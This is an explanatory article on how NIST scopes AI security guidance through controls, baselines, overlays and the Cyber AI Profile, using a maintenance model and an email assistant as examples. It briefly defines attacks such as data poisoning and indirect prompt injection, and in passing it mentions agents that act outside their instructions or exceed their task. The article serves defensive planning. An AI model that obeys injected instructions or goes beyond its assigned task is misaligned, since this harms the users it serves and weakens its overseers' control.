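# Scoping security guidance for AI systems by use case, system type and threat

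## What is scoped security guidance, and why do AI systems call for it?

Scoped security guidance is advice on protecting computer systems, written for a particular kind of system, job, part, reader or set of attacks. General guidance is written for everybody, so it has to leave a good deal of interpretation to whoever applies it. Both kinds exist for artificial intelligence (AI). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose catalogue of security measures many organisations already use, has been working since 2025 on scoped versions for AI.

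Most such guidance consists of controls, which are specific safeguards that an organisation puts in place. Under least privilege, for example, each person and program gets only the access their work requires. Input validation, another control, means checking data before a system acts on it. NIST's catalogue of controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, applies to information systems of any type.

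### Two AI systems compared

A manufacturer might use a model to predict when its machines will fail. The model receives readings from the firm's own sensors, the software raises a work order when a failure looks likely, and engineers later update the model with the repairs the machines actually needed. NIST (2026) uses this as one of two worked examples in an annotated outline of guidance for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast from data. Another firm might use an assistant that runs on a large language model, reads an employee's incoming email, drafts replies, and can open files or send messages through connected tools. Anyone who knows the employee's address can send text that the assistant will read.

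A fair amount of advice applies to both systems. Each operator should know which version of the model is running, limit who can change it and watch for unusual activity. NIST suggests applying least privilege by giving the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the monitoring software separate, unshared identities, and by limiting accounts to particular datasets, model files and computers. Little of this is specific to forecasting, so the assistant's operator could follow it with small changes.

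Other advice fits only one of the two systems. The manufacturer can restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, which NIST lists as a candidate safeguard for predictive systems, because a vibration reading comes from a known sensor and falls within a known range. An email assistant that accepted only trusted senders would fail at much of its job. Its operator has to assume that some messages will contain hostile instructions, and may want a person to approve anything the assistant sends or deletes. Advice about hostile instructions does not apply to the maintenance model, which takes in numbers. However, that model keeps changing in response to operating data, so somebody who falsifies sensor readings or repair records can distort its later forecasts. NIST also warns of update cycles that run out of control and exhaust the system's resources, a risk that does not arise for an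 assistant whose operator never retrains the model.

### Threats and the main attacks

A threat is anything that could harm a system by exposing information, corrupting it or making the system unavailable. In *Securing AI Systems* (2025), Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, of the Japan AI Safety Institute, sort attacks on AI into eleven types and tie each to those three kinds of damage. Five names come up constantly in guidance:

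- Data poisoning: the attacker plants or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly.
- Evasion: the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong output.
- Model extraction: the attacker queries a model and uses its answers to copy it or learn how it works.
- Privacy attacks: the attacker uses a model's outputs to learn about the data behind it, for instance whether one person's record was in the training set.
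- Prompt injection: the attacker places instructions in the text a model reads so that the model follows them.

Prompt injection is "indirect" when the instructions arrive in outside material, such as an email or a web page, rather than from the user. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, a NIST presentation (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), lists thirteen threats to a generative assistant that employees use for tasks such as summarising documents. The list includes indirect prompt injection and the compromise of connected resources, but not evasion, a standard worry for predictive models.

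The usual reference for this vocabulary is NIST's taxonomy of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which gives each attack an identifier. A draft successor with the same title (Hamin, 2026) appeared on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December 2026 (NIST, 2026). The draft adds an index of attacks on AI agents, which are systems that use models to choose and carry out actions through tools with limited supervision.

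### Ways of dividing guidance

Writers can cut guidance along several lines, and each answers a different question for the person reading it.

Dividing guidance by use case and system type lets readers tell whether advice applies to a system like theirs. A use case is a particular job that an AI system does in a particular setting. The system types in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* are predictive AI, generative AI (which creates text, images or other content), single agents, and groups of agents working together. Type alone does little to determine which advice applies. NIST gives two worked examples of predictive AI, one in a factory and one that screens job applicants' CVs, and strangers write the input only in the second.

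Someone who looks after one component of a system needs to know only what they must do about that component. A component is a part that an attacker can target, and a defender can protect, separately from the rest. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as examples. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A database team could use advice on training data without reading about weights.

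Guidance by role helps readers work out which security tasks are theirs and which they must rely on someone else to do. A role is the position from which a party affects security, such as model developer, system operator or end user. For example, a manufacturer that rents its forecasting model from a cloud company cannot protect the model's weights itself, but it can demand evidence from the supplier that they are protected, and it can control its own staff's access. NIST's outline assumes that developers analyse threats in a consistent way, whether they work in-house or for an outside vendor, but this leaves open how a buyer would check that the vendor had done so.

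Dividing guidance by threat helps an organisation work out what it is defending against and whether a given safeguard helps. The tool for this is a threat model, a structured account of what the organisation wants to protect, from whom, how an attack could proceed and what would stop it. NIST's outline tags the control against information leaking out of a system with the identifiers for model extraction and three privacy attacks. A firm whose model holds no secrets and isn't worth copying could reasonably give that control low priority.

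Use case, system type and threat overlap as ways of scoping guidance. Of the five use cases that NIST proposes for its control overlays (published sets of controls adapted to a technology or setting), four describe kinds of system and the fifth, for AI developers, describes a role. The overlap also produces repetition. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by system type and then by the attacker's objective, so model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model itself, has three separate identifiers. They sorted attacks by technique to avoid this.

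### Adapting existing controls or writing new ones

An AI system is mostly ordinary software. Kiribuchi and colleagues define it as an information system that has AI models among its components. The servers, accounts and databases around the model have their usual weaknesses, and NIST ties the security of AI closely to that of the infrastructure it runs on.

AI models, however, have parts and failures that ordinary security practice does not cover. A company's standard record of how its computers are set up may leave out machine learning libraries, model architectures and data pipeline configurations. A minor configuration change can considerably alter a model's behaviour without causing a crash. An attacker may also recover training data by asking the model questions, without breaking into the network.

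One response is that existing controls need only adapting. Pillitteri and Vassilev told their audience that controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". Their reasons were that many organisations know the SP 800-53 controls and may already have them in place, and that NIST has published procedures for assessing them. When NIST advertised the event, it said organisations "don't have to start from scratch". NIST also says its general risk management process is technology neutral by design, so that it works for any information system without modification.

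NIST's outline for predictive AI adapts eleven example controls from its catalogue. It adds explanatory text to all eleven but doesn't change the requirements themselves. For the control on vulnerability scanning, it also fills in a parameter, so that scans take place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets. Six of the eleven are outside the starting set that NIST recommends for systems where a security failure would do moderate harm, so an organisation that had followed only that recommendation could well lack them.

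This supports adaptation less than it appears to, because NIST's method starts by matching known attacks to SP 800-53 controls, so it can only find controls already in that catalogue. NIST describes the eleven as illustrative and has asked reviewers to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

The opposing view is that AI needs its own catalogue. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe two partial ones: MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, and the AI Quality Management Guideline, which covers threats, weaknesses and controls specific to machine learning. One argument for a separate catalogue is that if the AI-specific content sits in notes under a general control, a busy reader can tick off the control and miss the note. Another is that a single control can cover quite different kinds of work. "Input validation", for example, applies to both sensor readings and emails in plain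 English. A programmer can write down what counts as a valid sensor reading, but nobody can do this for an email, because an honest request and a malicious instruction may use the same words.

On incident response, NIST has accepted part of this argument. Its Internal Report 8621, which summarises a workshop with more than 400 participants, warns that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. As MeriTalk explained in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a system that is technically secure can still do harm through a wrong output or an unsafe decision. Yet NIST largely plans to revise its existing incident guide, and may add a second part on misuse and malfunction. Separate guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sets out ten voluntary practices for agents that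 act outside their instructions during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov reported that these practices also draw on the existing incident guide.

Some of the evidence in this dispute fits either side. Melissa Ruzzi of AppOmni, a security vendor, complained to SiliconANGLE (2025) that another NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs others. NIST could fill that gap with a new catalogue or by adapting existing controls further. In June 2026 NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof, an extension of Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness, as support for securing AI through continuous monitoring and updating. SP 800-53 already has a control for continuous monitoring, which is on the list of candidates for predictive AI, so this approach is less of a break with established practice than it sounds.

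The two views differ on whether engineers can still work out what to do from an existing control when they are protecting a model. It seems they can for access, configuration and monitoring, given a page of explanation. The case for new text is much stronger for prompt injection and for agents that exceed their task. It probably matters less to engineers than to auditors whether that text goes into a new catalogue or is added to the old one, since a new catalogue would require auditors to assess the same system against two lists.

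### Voluntary guidance, technical standards and law

Nearly everything discussed so far is voluntary guidance, which an organisation may follow in full, in part or not at all. NIST says this explicitly about its AI overlays. A technical standard is a specification that a standards body adopts through a formal procedure, and it is often precise enough for an outsider to check compliance. Standards are also voluntary unless a contract or statute requires them, whereas laws bind an organisation whether or not it agrees.

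Voluntary commitments can become binding. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes several ways this could happen to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies voluntarily committed to internal controls and outside audits of their most advanced models. Customers may write such commitments into contracts, including contracts with suppliers who never signed the accord. Over time, common practice can come to define reasonable care in a lawsuit or an insurance policy, and legislators often base rules on what an industry already does. A signatory that breaks its public promise also risks legal action for deceptive practices. As commitments spread, they can be applied outside their original scope, so a measure meant for developers of frontier models may end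 up in the contract of a firm that only forecasts machine failures.

### "Artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence"

Anyone looking for recent US government guidance on AI has to search under two names. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, under which federal agencies use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The new name better conveys what the technology can do, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The Hindustan Times, which printed the order in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, described the aim as shifting negative public perceptions.

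So far, the change has affected only the wording of security guidance. The order gives SI the same meaning that AI already has in federal statute, and agencies need not alter earlier publications. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), but the project's older documents still say "AI". The new term can cause confusion because, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*, it was already a technical term. Researchers generally use it for systems that far exceed human ability, while federal usage now also includes systems such as a model that forecasts when a pump will break.

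The meaning of SI could still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition, which might be wider or narrower than the current definition of AI, though only Congress can enact one. The order does not bind private parties. In late November 2026, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, but a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

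## How do baselines, profiles and overlays make general guidance specific?

SP 800-53 is meant for every kind of information system, so it contains more than a thousand controls and control enhancements, grouped into twenty families such as access control (AC) and configuration management (CM). An enhancement strengthens or extends a base control, and its number appears in brackets after the control's. For example, SC-07 requires organisations to monitor and control traffic across a system's boundaries, and SC-07(10) adds measures to stop data from leaking out. Hardly any system needs the whole catalogue, so NIST publishes baselines, which shorten it according to how much harm a failure would cause, and overlays, which adapt it to a technology or setting. Profiles similarly tailor frameworks that list results to achieve instead of safeguards.

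### Baselines

An organisation first gives its system an impact level, a rating of the harm that a security failure would cause. It rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability separately as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating becomes the system's impact level. The manufacturer with the maintenance model might decide that leaked sensor readings would do little damage but that corrupted forecasts could stop a production line. It would rate confidentiality low and integrity moderate, so the system's impact level would be at least moderate.

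SP 800-53B, a companion to the catalogue, sets one security baseline for each level. The low baseline has 149 controls, the moderate 287 and the high 370, including enhancements. Federal agencies must start from these baselines, and other organisations may.

Even the high baseline leaves out well over half of the catalogue. An impact level also measures only harm, which is a bigger limitation for AI. An email assistant and a maintenance model could both rate as moderate. Their operators would then start from the same 287 controls, although only the assistant takes input that strangers can write.

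### Tailoring and overlays

Tailoring means adding, removing or adjusting controls, and setting their parameters, to fit a particular system. NIST names four operations when it describes its overlays. Applied to a predictive model, they might look like this:

- Selecting a control: SC-07(10) is in none of the three baselines, so an operator who fears that someone will copy the model has to add it.
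- Modifying a control: CM-03 requires staff to review and approve changes to a system's configuration. If a model retrains itself every night, the organisation might instead have staff approve the retraining procedure and the tests that each new version must pass.
- Supplementing a control: CM-08 requires an inventory of the system's components. A note could explain that for an AI system this includes model weights and training datasets.
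- Setting a parameter: SI-10 requires validity checks on whichever inputs the organisation names. The manufacturer could fill the blank with "sensor readings and repair records".

Some of these operations are more binding than others. A new parameter or a modified requirement changes what an auditor checks, while a supplement only affects how people read the requirement. NIST's outline for predictive AI consists almost entirely of supplements.

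An overlay collects tailoring decisions, so that specialists make them once and many organisations can reuse them. The manufacturer could start from the moderate baseline and then apply an overlay for predictive AI, which would add some controls and change others. An overlay can also be used without a baseline, as a complete list of controls for a narrow purpose. In either case, the organisation can tailor the controls further.

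An overlay amends a catalogue of controls, so it helps most when the reader already knows the catalogue. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a slide deck for a public meeting, lists the assumptions behind the agency's method for the AI overlays: the organisation already has a security programme, knows SP 800-53, and has chosen and implemented controls. An overlay would be less useful to a small firm that has done none of this.

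### Outcomes and profiles

Version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), published in 2024, lists outcomes an organisation should reach but does not prescribe how to reach them. It groups these outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The functions divide into categories, which divide further into a total of 106 subcategories.

One typical outcome, subcategory PR.AA-01 under Protect, is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. A hospital might achieve this with smart cards and a software company with keys stored on employees' phones. For readers who want specific safeguards, NIST maintains a crosswalk, a table that matches items in one framework to items in another. It links PR.AA-01 to fourteen SP 800-53 controls.

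A profile selects and ranks a framework's outcomes. An organisation can write its own to compare the outcomes it achieves today with those it wants to achieve. A Community Profile is written for a group with shared concerns, and NIST has produced them for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, among others. At a workshop in April 2025, NIST (2025) described a Community Profile as a common view from which organisations can explain where and why they deviate.

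Profiles and overlays therefore suit different readers. A head of security could use a profile to decide what next year's budget should cover. Engineers and auditors need the more exact wording of an overlay's controls, because two firms can meet PR.AA-01 in such different ways that the outcome alone gives little basis for a test.

A profile with a narrow subject can add to general guidance as well as set priorities within it. SP 800-218A, which NIST published in 2024, adapts the Secure Software Development Framework, a general set of practices for writing software, to generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. It rates development tasks as high, medium or low priority for people building such models. It also adds the practice of confirming the integrity of training and testing data before use, which includes looking for signs of data poisoning. Ranking the existing practices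 could not have covered this, because ordinary software has no training data.

### The Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader attempt. It is a Community Profile that applies the CSF to AI in general, and NIST released it as a preliminary draft, Internal Report 8596, on 16 December 2025. The draft is for readers who already have a cybersecurity programme and need to know what AI changes. It covers those changes in three parts, called focus areas.

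Secure covers protecting AI systems, including their supply chains, data and the other systems they rely on. The examples range from restaurants that use AI to forecast demand to power grids that use it to balance loads. Megas and colleagues argue that weaknesses in AI are harder to predict, find and diagnose than those in other software, and that some are hard to fix because they are inherent in the model or its training data.

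Defend covers an organisation's use of AI in its own security work. An AI tool might pick out the serious alerts from thousands and suggest a response. The draft lists these uses as "opportunities" and discusses their risks.

Thwart covers attackers who use AI. They can write more convincing phishing messages, generate malware that existing scanners miss, or have agents carry out several stages of an attack. These attacks also affect firms that have no AI of their own, so the Profile has a wider audience than guidance that covers only AI systems. Cuthill told NIST's press office that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three".

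The draft rates all 106 subcategories separately in each of three focus areas, which makes 318 ratings. A "1" means high priority, to be acted on first as resources allow. A "2" means moderate priority, to be acted on next. A "3" means "foundational", for outcomes that matter but may be less urgent, which Megas and colleagues distinguish from low priority. The ratings do not reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve. Megas and colleagues describe the rating process as subjective and based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. They also held public working sessions in 2025 to identify priorities. Organisations may raise or lower any rating to suit their circumstances.

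Some rows from the Govern function show how the ratings vary:

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-02: understand what stakeholders need and expect | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GV.OC-03: manage legal, regulatory and contractual duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GV.OC-04: communicate which services outsiders depend on | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GV.RM-02: state how much risk is acceptable | 2 | 2 | 1 |

GV.OC-04 is the easiest to follow. Under Secure, people need to know what an AI system is for, when it makes mistakes and what to do about them. Under Defend, organisations should explain how AI-based defences support the services that others rely on. The "3" under Thwart makes sense because an attacker's use of AI does not change which services a firm's customers need.

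GV.OC-03 is rated "1" only under Defend. The text there says that AI tools can summarise regulations and spot breaches, and that defensive tools must handle logs and personal data lawfully. Only the second point describes a risk. It is unclear whether the rating reflects the risk, the opportunity or both. A firm that does not use AI for defence could reasonably ignore the rating.

The wording and ratings for GV.RM-02 seem inconsistent. Under Secure and Defend, the draft tells organisations to include AI risks in their formal statements of risk tolerance and update them regularly, and rates this "2". Under Thwart, it says only that new recommendations "may be needed" as AI-enabled attacks emerge, yet gives this the higher rating of "1". GV.OC-02 has a clearer problem. The draft says it gives a reason for every "1" or "2", but for the "2" under Thwart it says only that standard practices apply.

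### Whether to keep the priorities

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Some commenters raised these problems, asking for clearer definitions, an account of the method, and an explanation of what it means for one subcategory to have three different ratings. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a public session on 28 April set out four options: refine the three levels, add a fourth for work that must come first, replace priority with a measure of how much AI changes each outcome, or, as NIST preferred, drop the ratings.

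NIST's main argument against the ratings is that the Profile's audience is too varied. A hospital and a shop will have different priorities, and either may already use another profile with its own ranking, which it would then have to reconcile with this one. NIST also fears that the ratings would quickly go out of date. It worries too that if the Profile gives an outcome a "3" but a firm considers it critical, the firm's security team may find it harder to get money for it.

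The case for keeping some ranking is also strong. In slides for its January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) reported that heads of security already had full workloads and "could benefit from prioritization". Without ratings, a small firm would have a long table and no indication of where to start. NIST argues that the explanatory text will help organisations set their own priorities, but this would be hardest for those with the least time. A profile about a technology can include rankings, as SP 800-218A does. Ranking is easier in that document because it covers one activity, whereas the Cyber AI Profile has to rate each outcome for everybody who uses AI, defends with it or might be attacked with it.

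The existing numbers are hard to defend because readers often cannot derive them from the text. However, the proposal to show how much AI changes each outcome deserved more attention than it got. A firm with a sound security programme could move past outcomes rated "minimal" and read closely those rated "substantial". These ratings would vary less between a hospital and a shop than urgency does, although they would still need regular updating.

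Dropping the priority ratings would also turn the draft into an annotated copy of the CSF, because it covers every subcategory and would no longer rank them. NIST points out that its existing profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing services also have no priorities.

### Leaving "AI" undefined

Ranking is difficult partly because the Profile is open to AI in "the broadest sense of the term". Megas and colleagues deliberately do not define AI. In a footnote, they quote the definition in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework but do not adopt it. Their examples include large language models and agents, but also search engines, expert systems, rules written by hand, and A* search, a decades-old method for finding the shortest route between two points.

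This means nobody has to settle whether a product counts as AI before using the advice, and a supplier cannot avoid a customer's questions by arguing that its forecasting tool is "just statistics". The text is also less likely to become obsolete when a new kind of model appears. NIST reports that participants at the January workshop wanted this, and that they warned against guidelines so specific that they would stop being useful as the technology changed.

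The drawback is that some of the draft's statements are untrue of systems it covers. For example, the statement "AI output is unpredictable" appears in a general consideration for GV.OC-05, which concerns services the organisation itself depends on. That is a fair warning about a chatbot, but a route finder that uses A* search will return the same route every time if it is given the same map and rules. Likewise, an expert system built from handwritten rules has no training data for an attacker to poison. Readers have to work out which advice applies, and those who know least about AI are the most likely to get it wrong.

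An undefined term also makes comparison harder. One bank might count every fraud rule as an AI system and another only its language models, so the two could report very different coverage even if they used similar technology. A Community Profile is meant to give organisations a common starting point, which is harder if they interpret its terms differently. Workshop participants told NIST that the Profile was on track to provide a consistent vocabulary for AI across industries, but the draft's glossary is still empty.

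On balance the choice is reasonable for a planning document, because wrongly excluding a risky system could leave it unprotected, which is worse than wasting some reading time on a simple one. The same choice would not work for an overlay, because an engineer needs to know whether a control applies to their system. The Profile could recover much of the lost precision without a general definition if every consideration named the types of AI it concerns. The Profile says it will point out considerations unique to particular types, though the GV.OC-05 example suggests it does not yet do so consistently.

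The executive order of September 2026 gives "super intelligence" the statutory meaning of AI. If the next draft adopts the new term, NIST may find it harder to say that the term has no fixed definition.

### Other changes under discussion

Participants at the January workshop asked for more examples of agents, and for use cases such as the security of industrial equipment. They also wanted a version that readers could filter and software could process. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists themes including governance, the stability of the Profile over time, and more specific guidance based on risk. The desire for a stable document conflicts somewhat with the desire for specific examples. NIST can ease this conflict by keeping the Profile general and putting detailed instructions in the overlays, which Megas and colleagues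 describe as the Profile's implementation-focused complement.

At the spring sessions, commenters objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which fills many cells of the draft. They said that organisations mean different things by standard practice, and that the phrase may hide places where AI does alter the risk. NIST would replace it with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". This is clearer, and fits cases such as encrypting stored model weights, which NIST says is no different from encrypting other stored data. But in its preferred definition of the new phrase, NIST still adds that the organisation's existing security activities are sufficient for AI systems. That is a stronger claim than the phrase itself, because a search that found no special risk may have missed one.

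NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on 5 May favours covering agents by adding text to selected subcategories. NIST thought that a separate section would be harder for organisations to apply, and that mentioning agents in every subcategory would give them too much prominence. The essay takes the same approach to zero trust, the principle that an organisation trusts no user, device or program by default and checks each request. NIST's slides for that session include a mock-up of a revised PR.AA-01, which calls for AI systems to have traceable credentials and narrow access to data, models and tools, and mentions agents alongside other AI.

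For supply chains, by contrast, NIST prefers a separate section on where models and data come from, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on 12 May. This could have the same drawback that NIST saw in a separate section on agents. Commenters disagreed about whether the Profile should mention AI bills of materials, which list what went into an AI system, such as its model version and training data. Some wanted them for audits, while others considered the standards too immature. NIST leans towards publishing a minimum list of fields in an appendix, but concedes that the work may distract from the Profile's main purpose. It also favours listing the roles that each subcategory involves.

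Outside the sessions, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked NIST to pay more attention to risks that arise after deployment, for instance when a company retrains a model. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the group also wanted the Profile to match NIST's existing frameworks for AI risk and secure software development, so that companies could use them together more easily.

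The most useful change for readers may be the format. NIST plans to publish the final version as a spreadsheet as well as a PDF, and prefers a layout with one combined sheet and a separate sheet for each focus area. The manufacturer could then scope the guidance for itself by opening the Secure sheet and hiding the rest. NIST's mock-ups also show a reader sorting the rows by priority, which won't be possible if the ratings are removed.

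None of these changes is final. NIST had planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, then hold a third workshop, possibly release a second draft, and publish the final Profile. In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page, by then titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the December 2025 draft. An organisation using the Profile now should record which version it followed, especially if its plans rely on the priority numbers.

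## How can guidance be divided by use case and type of system?

NIST's COSAiS project, which it renamed COSIS in October 2026, divides guidance mainly by what an AI system does. Other organisations divide it by how much of the system the reader owns, or by the reader's industry and experience with AI. COSAiS began on 14 August 2025, when NIST (2025) published a concept paper for a series of AI overlays. The paper responded to people at the first Cyber AI Profile workshop in 2025, who wanted guidance on controls as well as outcomes, according to remarks by NIST's Katerina Megas that MeriTalk reported.

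### NIST's five use cases

The concept paper proposes five use cases, each of which stands for a group of common, basic scenarios:

- Generative AI: employees use an assistant to summarise documents or analyse data.
- Predictive AI: an organisation recommends products or sorts job applications, for example.
- Single agent: an assistant acts on an employee's email, files and calendar, or a coding agent edits a company's software.
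- Multiple agents: several agents share a longer task. In the example that Anton Abaya of Pellera Technologies, a security vendor, gives in his summary of the paper, agents read expense receipts, check the claims against company policy and send approved ones for payment.
- AI developers: NIST would match SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and in its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, AI 800-1.

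Most of these cases divide further. In their 2025 slides, Pillitteri and Vassilev split the generative case into six variants, according to where the language model runs (on the organisation's own premises or with a third party) and where the assistant looks things up before it answers (in the organisation's own data, on the web, or in both). Anybody can publish a web page, so indirect prompt injection is an obvious concern in the four variants that use the web. It is a smaller concern where the assistant reads only internal files, provided those files don't include emails or attachments from outsiders.

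The generative case covers only "internal users", so it excludes a chatbot that answers customers on a company's website, even though strangers can type anything into it. NIST asked for comments on gaps in the five cases, and this seems a significant one.

The overlays also leave out ordinary security measures, such as policies, account management, configuration management and incident response, which NIST assumes readers' existing security programmes cover. NIST said that the overlays "will not be a comprehensive set of controls for securing an enterprise", according to NCTR's *Managing Cybersecurity Risks in AI Use and Development* (2025), a summary for US public pension funds.

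NIST's method for each case has four steps: describe the use case, assess its risks, choose and tailor controls, and compare these with the controls the organisation already has. The last step can reveal both missing controls and controls that cover only some components, since, as Pillitteri and Vassilev point out, organisations do not apply every control to every component. For instance, a firm might check its servers for unauthorised software changes but never check the files that hold its model's weights. An attacker could then replace the model even though the firm's records list the right control.

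### The two predictive cases

Predictive AI is the only use case for which NIST has published sample overlay entries, in the annotated outline of January 2026. The concept paper had four predictive scenarios, which Abaya lists:

| | Proprietary data | Public-facing input |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party model | Automating a business process | Spotting possible malicious activity |
| On-premises model | Credit underwriting | Sorting CVs |

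In this arrangement, each combination came with a different job, so it was hard to see what difference the hosting made. In the outline, NIST instead considers two jobs, each with both an on-premises and a third-party model. The first is the predictive maintenance described earlier, which uses the firm's own sensor data. The second is recruitment, where the model screens CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed, and the firm updates the model after interviews and hires.

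The new arrangement is better for studying hosting, since a reader can keep the job the same and change only where the model runs. But it still ties each job to one source of data. Maintenance always uses proprietary data and recruitment always takes public-facing input, so neither case shows what happens when a firm combines the two. Credit underwriting often combines them, because a lender uses its own records along with information from the applicant.

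NIST considers each case at the training, deployment and maintenance stages of the model's life cycle. The same attacker has different opportunities at each stage. A job applicant normally has no access to the recruitment model's original training data, but can word a CV to get a better score once the model is in use. If the applicant gets an interview, the interview result may go into the model's next update. An attacker who submitted many applications could therefore try to influence later versions of the model, although the interviewers' judgement would limit the effect.

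A fourth label, "continuous", marks controls that apply throughout. Of the eleven sample entries, five have this label and a sixth lists all three stages, which appears to mean the same thing. The other five cover only some stages. The entry on preventing leaks, SC-07(10), covers deployment and maintenance, on the reasoning that ordinary IT measures may be enough to prevent leaks during training. The entry on baseline configuration, CM-02, covers training and maintenance but not deployment. The omission is odd, because a firm also needs a record of how it set up the model that is running.

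So far the two cases have had little effect on the advice. NIST says it tailors the controls for each use case, yet none of the eleven entries gives different instructions for maintenance and recruitment, or for on-premises and third-party models. Three entries mention outside vendors, but only in advice that the methods should be consistent whoever develops the system.

Some of the 48 further controls and enhancements that NIST proposes for the overlay matter much more for some systems than for others. Eight concern personal data, including consent and the removal of identifying details. These are important for a recruitment model but nearly irrelevant to one that reads vibration sensors. Automatic voltage controls and temperature alarms make sense for a firm with its own servers, but a firm that rents a model from a cloud company has no server room of its own to install them in. If NIST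 publishes all of these as one list, readers will have to do much of the scoping themselves.

### What an overlay adds to a control

The entry for AC-06, least privilege, shows what the finished overlays might look like. It has six fields:

| Field | Entry for AC-06 | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Control ID and name | AC-06, Least Privilege | Where to find the full requirement |
| In the moderate baseline | Yes | The organisation probably has this control already |
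| Life-cycle phase | Continuous | The advice applies from training onwards |
| Assumptions | Access to the AI system may be part of the organisation-wide access system | AI may not need a separate one |
| Control tailoring | New discussion text only | What least privilege means for a predictive system |
| Attack identifiers | AML.011 and AML.013 | The control helps against model poisoning and data poisoning |

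Teams can use the baseline field to sort the work quickly. A "yes" means the team should check whether an existing control covers the AI system, while a "no" may mean setting up a new control.

Most of the new material is in the tailoring field, where NIST applies least privilege to services, models and pipelines as well as people. A pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares data and trains the model. The maintenance model's nightly retraining job, for example, needs to read repair records and save a new version of the model, but it does not need to edit the records or put the new version into service. If one account can do all of these things, an attacker who steals its password can poison the data, retrain the model and release the result. With separate accounts, the attacker would need several passwords to do the same.

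NIST adds that the access people and programs need will change over the life cycle. A data scientist might need the full training set while building a model but not after its release. An organisation that reviews access rights once a year could easily miss such a change, so it would make sense to review them whenever the model moves to a new stage.

The attack identifiers show why a control is included and help readers judge whether they need it. For AC-06, least privilege, they cover only the two kinds of poisoning. The control also makes it harder for an employee to copy the model's weights, so a reader who relied on the identifiers alone would underestimate it.

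NIST's template allows for more than the AC-06 entry contains. Besides setting parameters and rewording the requirement, an entry can suggest controls from outside SP 800-53, list further reading, and explain how the advice differs between on-premises and third-party models. That explanation would be valuable for AC-06, because a manufacturer that rents its model cannot decide who may open the weights file.

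The most concrete advice in the entry is also the least firm, because NIST says only that organisations "consider" assigning separate identities to pipelines and services. A firm could decide that this was too much trouble and still claim to have followed the overlay. An auditor might object under AC-06 itself, but would have to argue from the general requirement. This flexibility is reasonable in a draft for organisations of every size, but a modified requirement would be more useful than more discussion for those who want guidance precise enough to test.

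### The planned series and its schedule

NIST plans to publish the overlays as a series of reports, in this order:

1. IR 8605: overview and methodology
2. IR 8605A: using and fine-tuning predictive AI
3. IR 8605B: adapting and using generative AI
4. IR 8605C: security controls for AI developers
5. IR 8605D: single-agent and multi-agent systems

The five use cases become four overlays because one volume covers both kinds of agent system. The outline gives no reason for the order. Predictive AI is a sensible place to test the method, since its attacks are relatively well understood and existing controls fit it fairly well. But organisations with agents must wait longest, even though the case for new text is much stronger for agents.

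They may wait longer than NIST intended. In 2025 NIST aimed to issue its first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. It planned to release drafts of the other volumes through 2026 and 2027, and to finalise the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources.

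When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, nearly four months after that quarter ended, the page still had only the outline. The update included the project's new name but no new date or reason for the delay. No draft of IR 8605 seems to have appeared in the following weeks.

The delay may spare NIST from having to revise the overlays' references within a year of publishing them. The outline's sample entries cite attack identifiers from the 2025 taxonomy, and NIST has since released a draft successor to that taxonomy. In the meantime, an organisation can use the outline as a checklist, but it shouldn't claim to comply with an overlay that does not yet exist.

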